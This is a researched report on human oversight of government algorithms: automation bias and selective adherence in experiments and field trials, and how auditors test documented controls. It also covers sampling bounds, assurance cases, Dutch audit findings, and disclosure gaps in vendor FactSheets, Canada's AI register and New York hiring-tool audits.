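People may also follow advice selectively. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with Dutch participants. In the first, participants considered a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This result is narrow, because the comparison would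 not detect people following bad advice equally from both sources.

The next experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from human experts, so it probably comes from the recipient's prejudice rather than anything specific to algorithms.

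The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran this version shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. Officials may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If awareness was the reason, the effect could fade as officials forget the scandal, and an agency would have to test its staff again.

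In Gaudeul and colleagues' main test, professionals who preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but the AI made this tendency neither stronger nor weaker. This result offers little support for the paper's conclusion that professionals, too, followed the generic AI more often when it matched their own preferences.

Selective adherence can make the results of a fair model unfair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 honest citizens and 100 honest migrants, from two groups of equal size. If officials dismiss 40 of the flags against citizens but 20 of those against migrants, 60 honest citizens and 80 honest migrants still face an investigation.

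Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky, where a reform set a default bail decision based on risk scores. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Virginia, judges who deviated from a sentencing algorithm were more lenient towards young people, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that being Black was associated with longer sentences.

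In Allegheny County, overrides had the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and others, which found that workers' decisions narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9 percent, from the 20 percent the algorithm alone would have produced. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate, but it does mean that an auditor can't assume overrides will help or harm a minority. The auditor has to count overrides separately for each group and distinguish those that made the outcome harsher from those that made it milder.

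### Randomised trials in a court and a university

Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues studied real judges, who can send people to jail, unlike participants in laboratory experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study as the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk assessments in judicial decisions. It covered 1,891 US pretrial cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score for the risks of releasing a defendant before trial, in some cases but not others.

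Showing judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges who saw it agreed with its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but they would have made most of the same decisions without it. An agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a score influences people. Showing the assessment also did not significantly change the rates of false positives and false negatives, and this held across gender and race.

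The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. If the judges saw the assessment in about half of the cases, the trial could reliably detect only changes of about 6 percentage points or more in an outcome that occurs 30 percent of the time.

The judges may also have given the score little weight out of good judgment rather than algorithm aversion. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that its recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the judges' unaided decisions and were unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail.

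In 2022, Lee and colleagues ran a trial at a selective US university to test whether an arbitrary difference between two models affected who got in. They trained the models on slightly different sets of past admissions decisions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers saw no measure of uncertainty.

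This design has two advantages for public bodies. Nobody receives a score from a model known to be worse, and the researchers don't need to know who deserved a place.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score increased the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they conclude that the decisions were largely unaffected by which score the officers saw. The interval includes an increase of one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, since only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted.

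The result shows that the officers didn't follow the score mechanically. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score to direct their attention, never as a cut-off. The trial didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Two years after his experiment with Chen, Green published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight. He argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use.

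An agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than its staff and, when critics find errors, reply that a person makes the decision. Green cites Austria's employment service, which praised the precision of its algorithm for assessing jobseekers but also called it just a "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on frontline staff, who chose neither the system nor its purpose.

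Green makes a similar criticism of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court required a written list of concerns about the tool and relied on judges to use their discretion. Green argues that a warning does not make an unreliable score reliable. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green sees no reason to use scores if they may only support decisions that judges would have made anyway.

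The best reply to Green is that oversight can work when staff have independent information and real freedom to disagree, as in Allegheny County. Other evidence supports this. In a Georgia State University trial that used an algorithm to help advise students, researchers estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues. A minority of the judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of extra details such as aggravating circumstances.

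The JRC experiment fits this reply. The professionals were free to disagree with the generic model, but they had no information beyond what it used. They could improve on it only by weighing the same facts better, and they did no better than chance.

However, information and discretion are not enough to ensure good decisions. The weaker judges in Angelova's study also had extra information, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The Kentucky judges used their discretion in a way that widened a racial gap.

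Green's claim about people's abilities is therefore too broad, although he acknowledges the Allegheny result. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start. He does not propose removing people from decisions. Because oversight works in some offices and fails in others, it still makes sense to put the burden of proof on the agency.

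The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test. Sele and Chugunova's experiment offers some support, because a human in the loop made automated decisions both more popular and less accurate. But the experiment does not show that governments have adopted systems they would otherwise have rejected.

### Attempts to improve oversight

Policies often require explanations of a system's output, but experimental results have been discouraging. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its errors. Walter (2023) describes an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Researchers report in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine) that people did not learn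 to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The professionals in the JRC's experiment saw how the AI had graded each characteristic but still did no better than those without AI.

Displaying the model's confidence has not clearly helped either. Sargeant and colleagues favour warnings on uncertain predictions, mainly for legal reasons, but note that people struggle to interpret uncertainty and sometimes make worse decisions when they see it. A warning is probably most useful when the official can then check something, such as a missing payslip, and less useful when the model is unsure whether someone will reoffend, because the official can't look up the answer.

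Officials could also make an initial decision before they see the score. This protects their independent judgment, but they may then hardly use the advice. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on predicting reoffending, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases when they saw the algorithm's advice. If the advice is good, most of its benefit is lost. The procedure is still very useful to auditors, because the log contains the official's judgments from before and after seeing the score, and so shows in whose cases the judgment changed and in which direction.

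According to Green, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Practice with known errors may work better, but the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A consistently accurate system may therefore need planted errors to keep its supervisors alert.

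This could backfire, because in other experiments people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes relied on it too little, even when it outperformed the human alternative. The training should therefore also show staff how often the system is right. It should probably take place before they handle live cases, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour.

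Changing working conditions may reduce overreliance on algorithms more than changing what people see on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance, while being accountable to others for decisions reduced it.

Feedback may help too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that lay people predicted reoffending relatively well in one experiment in which they immediately learned whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without such feedback. Few officials get it. The professionals whom the JRC interviewed complained that they could not judge their own performance or the AI's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their results and possible biases.

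### From the laboratory to a caseload

Laboratory participants usually get a short, tidy list of facts, often the same ones the model used. Officials have phone calls, letters and years of case notes. Some of this material reveals the model's mistakes and some is distracting, so a laboratory test can miss both the errors officials would catch and the ones they would add. Officials may also face a reprimand or a lawsuit for a bad choice, while participants lose a few euros.

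Laboratory tasks also tend to have a known answer, such as the number of sums someone solved. *Automation bias* is harder to establish when nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, because it is then difficult to show that the AI misled the official. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about hiring, where discrimination under EU law depends largely on context.

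The field evidence suggests that professionals often resist scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on them too much, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it and few deferred to it. The JRC's results are a reason for caution about such self-reports.

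Judges and admissions officers also have more status and freedom than most people who process benefit claims. A clerk with a daily target may behave more like the Polish job centre staff, who almost never changed a profile. Police officers in London had the authority to reject matches from a live facial recognition system, but according to research that Green cites, they judged matches correct three times as often as they really were. An agency should not assume its staff will behave like the people in any of these studies.

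An agency could measure how much a score influences its officials' decisions by withholding the score in a random share of cases and comparing the final decisions. To detect a fall in the refusal rate from 30 to 25 percent, it would need about 1,250 cases with the score and 1,250 without. If it can't withhold scores but is replacing its model with one of similar accuracy, it could randomly show officials the old or the new score, as Lee and colleagues did. Neither trial would show whether the decisions get better, so the agency would also need a blind review of a sample from each group.

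## How auditors check documented safety measures

An agency can document its tests of staff and the model, along with its procedures, training materials and risk assessments. The auditor then has to check whether the documented measures exist and whether they worked. In its public record for the Universal Credit advances model, DWP calls the human decision on each request the "ultimate safeguard". But the entry for required training is "N/A", and the entry for risks and mitigations repeats the department's conclusion that there are minimal concerns about discrimination, without naming any risk or mitigation. Reviewers may not need training on the model, because they don't know which requests it referred, but they do need training in recognising fraud, and the record doesn't mention any.

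### Nine documents to ask for

| Document | A question it should answer | Where the EU's AI Act requires it |
|---|---|---|
| System description | What is the system for, and which decisions use its output? | Provider's technical documentation |
| Data record | Where did the data come from, and do they represent the people the system screens? | Technical documentation |
| Test reports | Who tested which version, on whom, and with what result for each group? | Technical documentation, with signed and dated reports |
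| Risk register | When did someone last reassess each risk? | Technical documentation |
| Oversight instructions | What must officials check before they accept the output? | Provider's instructions for use |
| Change log | Who changed the model or its cut-off, and who approved the change? | Technical documentation, for the provider's changes only |
| Incident log | What went wrong, and how did the agency find out? | Reports to regulators, for serious incidents only |
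| Monitoring plan | Who measures what, how often, and which result triggers action? | Technical documentation |
| Complaints record | How many people complained, and how many were right? | Not required as a record |

Several of these questions come from an audit framework by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the Dutch national audit office. Its *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) presents the framework as a list of risks, each with a question for the auditor.

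The provider of a high-risk AI system prepares the technical documentation required by the AI Act. If a benefits office later lowers the system's cut-off or receives 200 complaints, the evidence is in the office's own records.

The Act requires providers and deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year may therefore find that a deployer has deleted the logs from before July. Public bodies should keep the logs for at least one full audit cycle, if data protection law allows it.

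The documents are most useful when the auditor compares them with each other. If the change log shows a new cut-off in March but the last test report dates from January, nobody has tested the current system. If 40 people complained about the same kind of mistake but the incident log is empty, nobody is reading the complaints for patterns. The auditor should also check when staff created the files, because twelve monthly risk reviews saved on the same afternoon are poor evidence that staff did a review each month.

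### What the standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside firm can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment for a particular system, but contains no requirements for certification.

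A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an organisation has a process for finding problems. It doesn't show that the organisation has found them, or that a fraud model treats women fairly. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* describes this weakness in ordinary benefit payments. The Dutch minister of social affairs relied on quality reviews of the audit departments at two benefit agencies. These reviews covered whether the departments followed the right process, not whether their checks on the lawfulness of payments were effective. In June 2024 it emerged that one of the agencies, UWV, might have got tens of thousands of disability benefits wrong since 2020. The minister replied that a further review would add no insight, but accepted that the affair raised questions about what the reported lawfulness figures meant.

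The EU is developing its own standards for the AI Act. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but only once the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself create this presumption. The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and their delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027. They released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. When a provider says it complies with "the European standard", the auditor should therefore ask for the standard's number and check whether that standard is still a draft, has been published, or has also been listed in the Journal.

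### Three levels of checking a control

Auditors check whether a control's design addresses the harm, whether the organisation put it in place, and whether it worked throughout the period. The table applies these three checks to the claim, made by many agencies, that a trained official reviews every flag.

| Level | Question | Evidence | A finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would this review catch wrongful flags if staff did it as written? | The procedure, the training materials and a list of the records reviewers can open | Reviewers see only the score and the data behind it |
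| Implementation | Has the agency set it up? | One flag followed from the model to the decision, the software settings and the training register | The software lets a flag through without a review |
| Operation | Did it happen every time, all year? | The model's log of all flags, matched to reviews, and a random sample of case files | Temporary staff reviewed flags in August before their training |

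At the third level, each part of the claim needs its own test. To check the word "every", the auditor must start from the flags the model produced, not from the office's list of completed reviews. If the model produced 5,000 flags and the review queue received 4,940, a sample from the queue would miss the 60 cases that never reached it. In its 2022 audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer found that organisations did not always compare a system's input with its output in this way. They often assumed that a process had worked if it produced no error messages.

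The auditor can check that reviewers were trained without taking a sample, because a computer can match the reviewer and date of all 4,940 reviews against the training register in seconds. Sampling saves work only when checking that cases were reviewed, because someone has to read the case files and judge whether the official looked at the evidence.

The second level includes checking that the software calculates what the documents describe. The Dutch probation service used the OXREC algorithm to help predict whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend, and judges used the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), inspectors found that the formulas for the two groups had been swapped since 2018. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik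 door reclassering* (2026) estimates that this led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of the recommendations. DutchNews.nl puts the error rate at 20 percent and reports that most errors underestimated the risk.

An auditor with the correct formulas and a few old cases could have found the swap by recalculating the scores. OXREC's developers had also based it on old data about Swedish prisoners. Recalculation would not have revealed this design flaw, because software can apply an unsuitable formula correctly. The probation service has stopped using the algorithm. The service's director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of it, but thought this very unlikely.

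### What 60 clean cases show

Suppose the auditor reads 60 randomly chosen case files and finds a proper review in every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of drawing 60 cases without a failure is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes the chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 4.9 percent. In an office with 5,000 flags a year, that is more than 240 flags without a proper review. If the auditor finds one failure among the 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7 percent.

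| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases.

Financial auditors already use upper limits on the possible error. The Algemene Rekenkamer gave a negative verdict on a Dutch budget item for surviving relatives because the errors could have been as high as €320,000, above the permitted maximum of €280,000, even though the most likely amount was €140,000. An auditor of an algorithm could use the same rule. If a deployer has promised that no more than 3 percent of flags will go without a proper review, the auditor needs 99 clean cases, rather than 60, to confirm it.

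Random samples are a poor way to look for rare, severe harms. If one flag in 1,000 led an official to stop the only income of a family that was entitled to it, this would happen to five families a year in the example office, but a random sample of 60 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore also read every file in which the agency stopped all payments, every successful appeal and every complaint about hardship. Planted test cases can show whether officials would notice the danger. For harms this serious, an agency should also have a control that doesn't depend on one person's attention, such as software that requires a second official's approval before stopping a family's only remaining payment.

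Failures can also cluster in time. If the trained reviewers were all away for one week in August, a random sample of 60 cases from the whole year has about a 31 percent chance of missing that week. Auditors can largely avoid this problem by drawing some cases from every week, and extra ones from holidays and the days after a software update.

### Assurance cases

After testing individual controls, an auditor still has to decide whether the system as a whole is acceptable. One way to organise the evidence is an assurance case, which engineers have long used for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. An assurance case states a claim about the system, gives the argument for it, attaches evidence to each step, and lists the doubts that would defeat the claim, which engineers call defeaters.

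A benefits office might claim that fewer than 1 percent of honest applicants lose money because of a mistaken flag. Its argument would be that the model wrongly flags few honest applicants, officials catch most of these mistakes, and appeals correct most of the rest. If the model wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants, officials cancel 70 percent of those flags, and the remaining flags all lead to refusals, then 1.5 percent of honest applicants lose money before any appeal. Appeals would have to reverse more than a third of these refusals for the claim to hold.

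The evidence would be a fairness test, a sample of cases that independent reviewers decided again, and the appeal records. Each has an obvious defeater:

- The agency may have tested the model on last year's applicants, who differed from this year's.
- Officials may have known about the test and taken more care than usual.
- The people worst affected may be the least likely to appeal.

The agency has to answer each doubt with more evidence or accept it in writing. The method's main advantage over a folder of documents is that readers can see which evidence supports which part of the claim, and what is missing. It also makes updates easier, because if the provider replaces the model, the agency knows that the first piece of evidence no longer applies and that it cannot rely on the claim until it has tested the new version.

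A common objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

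The list of defeaters is meant to prevent this, but authors who believe in their system tend to list the doubts they can answer. It is better to have someone outside the project, with the same access to staff and data, write the case against the system. A full assurance case takes a lot of skilled work, so a small municipality might write one only for its most serious potential harm.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

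Few audit offices have checked such measures across several public bodies and published the results. The Netherlands Court of Audit did so in 2022. Its framework, described in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. General IT controls are basic measures such as restricting who can open or change a system. The court links ethical principles to the questions in the other four areas instead of scoring ethics separately.

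The court chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on people or businesses, and seemed especially likely to have problems, so the results don't represent the whole government. The organisation had to explain and document what it had done about each risk. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the team then compared the ratings. If a control was ineffective, the remaining risk counted as high unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk on any key element was high.

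| Purpose of the algorithm | User | Result and main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Assess medical fitness to drive | Driving licence authority | Met the requirements |
| Match traffic fines to addresses | Fine collection agency | Met the requirements |
| Alert municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange body | Met the requirements |
| Assess claims for Covid-19 business support | Enterprise agency | Failed on IT controls |
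| Assess claims for rent allowance | Benefits department of the tax authority | Failed on IT controls |
| Assess state pension claims | Social Insurance Bank | Failed on IT controls |
| Predict where and when crime is likely | Police | Failed: no bias checks or privacy assessment, weak IT controls |
| Check whether a foreign national is already registered | Migration directorate | Failed: no clear agreements with the supplier, IT controls not shown to work |
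| Check the quality of passport photos | National Office for Identity Data | Failed: no clear agreements with the supplier, no privacy assessment |

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This was the most common problem, and it had little to do with AI. It affects every other finding, because if anyone could have changed the cut-off without leaving a trace, a fairness test from January is weak evidence about decisions in June.

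The passport photo case is the clearest example of how a bad contract can keep an agency from checking its own algorithm. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm without agreeing with the supplier on how it should work, and could not check whether it still worked properly. The office didn't know which variables the software used. If the software had rejected more photos of people from some ethnic groups, the office could not have found out. The auditors could inspect most of the other models and explain broadly how they worked, so secrecy was a smaller obstacle than one might expect from the debate about black boxes.

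The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. They checked whether organisations had effective measures against bias but did not compare error rates between groups themselves, so a pass did not show that error rates were similar across groups.

The state secretary for digitalisation then asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them. Based on their answers, she concluded that they could. Several organisations rejected some or all of the findings. The court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying, and noted that its requirements came from existing laws and standards.

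### Later audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), and they reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The court found that the organisations did not know whether 35 percent of the systems in use performed as expected, in some cases because nobody had set a goal. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5 percent appeared in the public register. The court warned that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

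The Algemene Rekenkamer has since returned to testing individual algorithms. In its 2025 audit, it examined a model that UWV uses to find people who may have lost their job through their own fault, and so may not qualify for unemployment benefit. Of the files that staff investigate, 70 percent come from the model and 30 percent from a random sample, and staff don't know which are which. They found culpable unemployment in 17 percent of the model's cases and 5.5 percent of the random ones.

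DWP has the same safeguard for its advances model. At UWV, investigations found no fault by 83 percent of the people the model selected. UWV had good controls for most of the 55 risks the court checked. But it had not properly separated the roles of the system's administrators or secured its process for making changes, so someone could have altered the algorithm unnoticed. UWV tested for indirect discrimination by age and sex, but not yet by race or nationality.

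The next audit covered iTrechter, software that the Dutch police use to search data from number-plate cameras for patterns of suspicious driving. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled fully or in part. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile in advance, profiles may run for at most a year, and officers need more than one match before they can use their powers.

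The weaknesses concern the design, existence and operation of controls. The form for requesting a profile is flawed in design because it doesn't ask about indirect discrimination. The privacy assessment that the law required did not exist, because the police never carried it out. The procedure also required the police to justify the data they used, but for some profiles they did not do so adequately, which is a failure of operation. The team that the court studied kept no record of what its matches led to, so nobody can calculate how many drivers officers stopped needlessly, or whether this happened more to some groups than others.

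Audit offices don't always examine controls so closely. *DWP's approach to innovation*, published by the UK's National Audit Office in October 2026, considers the benefits department's culture, its appetite for risk and six examples of innovation. It concludes that the department has many of the building blocks it needs, such as trying out new tools before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently. These findings are useful for judging how the department is run, but they can't replace a test of whether the safeguards around a particular model worked.

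### Amsterdam's register entry

Amsterdam had more documents for Smart Check than most deployers have for any system. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment, an ethical guide and a quick scan of information security. It also says it used the court's audit framework. An auditor who counted documents would have rated the project highly, but the register entry links only to the data protection assessment.

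The city based its claim of more equal treatment on an analysis it did before the pilot. The pilot then revealed biases against women and Dutch applicants. The entry gives no figures, date or model version for the analysis. The claim may have been an honest account of that analysis, but it was no longer a fair description of the system after the pilot.

The city also promised in the register to monitor the model closely during the pilot. It did, and the results led it to stop. However, the control for updating the public record failed. Someone entered September 2023 as the end date but left the statement that the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and the entry still doesn't give the answer.

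## What studies of published assessments and audits found

Most outsiders cannot test an agency's controls, so they depend on the documents that agencies and their suppliers publish. Researchers have studied several collections of these documents, including Canada's federal AI register, the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools, and forms in which vendors describe their AI products to American cities. Most of the documents explain what a system is for, but few contain good evidence of how well it works. When a document is missing, it is often impossible to tell whether anyone has broken a rule.

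### What vendors tell governments

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open questions about a product, including its training data, performance and any independent evaluations. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms. Its reviewers mainly check that the forms are complete, and each government judges the answers itself.

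In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on this. 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another ten vendors named the type of data, such as old project files from municipal permit offices, but rarely said where it came from. A city could not tell from these answers whether the data came from similar places.

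Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Vendors that gave a figure often did not describe the test behind it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the evaluations used a public dataset, so agencies could not repeat them or use them to compare products.

A city can check a vendor's claim of 90 percent accuracy with a fairly small test. If the city gives the product 200 real questions from residents, and staff judge 160 of the answers correct, the accuracy is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 74 to 85 percent. The vendor's figure is above that range, so it does not hold in that city, though it may be true elsewhere.

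### Why vendors disclose so little

Many vendors treated the form as advertising, because the registry is also a marketplace where potential customers may first see their product. One small vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. In response to a question about performance, another vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure helps a city estimate savings but does not show how many reports contain mistakes. Some buyers also had little interest in technical detail. A city finance specialist told the researchers that what mattered was how the product solved the problem.

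Vendors also worried about legal exposure, because competitors may be able to use US public records laws to request whatever a vendor sends to an agency. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge".

Some vendors did not have the information. Many build their products on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and have never seen its training data.

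If a vendor fears that competitors will see its test results, a city could inspect them without keeping a copy, as far as public records law allows. If the vendor doesn't know the answer, confidentiality won't help, and the city has to test the product itself.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a dialogue. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a city could ask who the reviewers are, what they can see and how often they change a result. A privacy specialist at one city recalled that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city and knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and advise governments to combine the sheets with audits, pilots or tests.

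The evidence for this dialogue is weaker than the evidence on what the sheets omit. It comes mostly from interviewees' own accounts, and the researchers, who volunteered in the coalition, did not count how often a vague answer led to a follow-up question. A city in a hurry may file the form and sign the contract without following up. It could prevent this by requiring written answers to its follow-up questions before anyone signs.

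### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal organisations. They coded what each entry disclosed about the algorithm and its uncertainty, the organisation around it, and the discretion of the staff who use it. One researcher did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the other three. They did not measure how consistently different people would code the same entries.

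About 86 percent of the systems are tools for government employees. The entries typically describe a tool's technical abilities and the time it should save. Almost a quarter do not specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes. Some state that a person makes the final decision, but they rarely explain how that person checks the system.

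The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool produces ranked matches and flags high-risk travellers and goods. It uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry does not make clear whether officers must act on a flag or may ignore it. A traveller who is repeatedly stopped would not learn from the register how the flag affected the officer's decision or how to challenge it.

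Some systems may be missing. Das and colleagues found nothing under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications. The department may have described it differently or may not consider it AI. Either way, an applicant who has read about Chinook in the news cannot look it up by name.

The study covers only the register, so a safeguard missing from an entry may still exist. Das and colleagues treat omissions as meaningful across the whole register, but many are probably harmless. For example, a translation tool for office documents does not need an appeals procedure. A separate count for systems that influence decisions about individuals would have been more useful.

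### How many required assessments are public

Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments among the AI systems in Canada's register. Departments must publish an assessment only for systems that make or support administrative decisions, but the register covers a wider range of AI systems, including many still in development. Das and colleagues also cite a university project that tracks automated government tools in Canada, which found public government assessments for only about 12 of 303 tools (4 percent).

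Many of the 303 tools may not need an assessment because they play no part in administrative decisions, so the 96 percent figure does not show how often departments ignored the rule. To calculate the share of required assessments that departments have published, researchers would need a list of the systems that require one. The government could provide it by adding a field to the register where each department either links to its assessment or explains why the directive does not apply.

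### Why silence is hard to interpret in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has the same problem. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare each tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

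In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the small number of published audits does not show that about 95 percent of employers broke it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) come close to that conclusion in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* when they write that fewer than 5 percent of "covered employers" published an audit. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion.

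If an employer gives a model's score 60 percent of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview 40 percent, the law requires an audit. Another employer could use the same model with the weights reversed and not need one. Job seekers cannot see the weights and have no formal way to challenge an employer's judgement that the law does not apply.

An audit may be missing for other reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have put the report on an obscure page of its website, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

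Employers' discretion can also make the tools look better in published audits than they are. An employer that publishes a poor result gives evidence to anyone who might sue it for discrimination. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, 80 with good results and 20 with bad ones. If half of the employers with good results publish them but only a tenth of the others do, there will be 40 good published audits and two bad ones. About 95 percent of the published audits will be good, compared with 80 percent of all the tools.

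The real results were similarly favourable. Wright and colleagues collected reports containing 386 rate ratios, 96 percent of which were above 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. They think employers' discretion may help explain this.

### What the New York audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city has no central collection, so a team of six people spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

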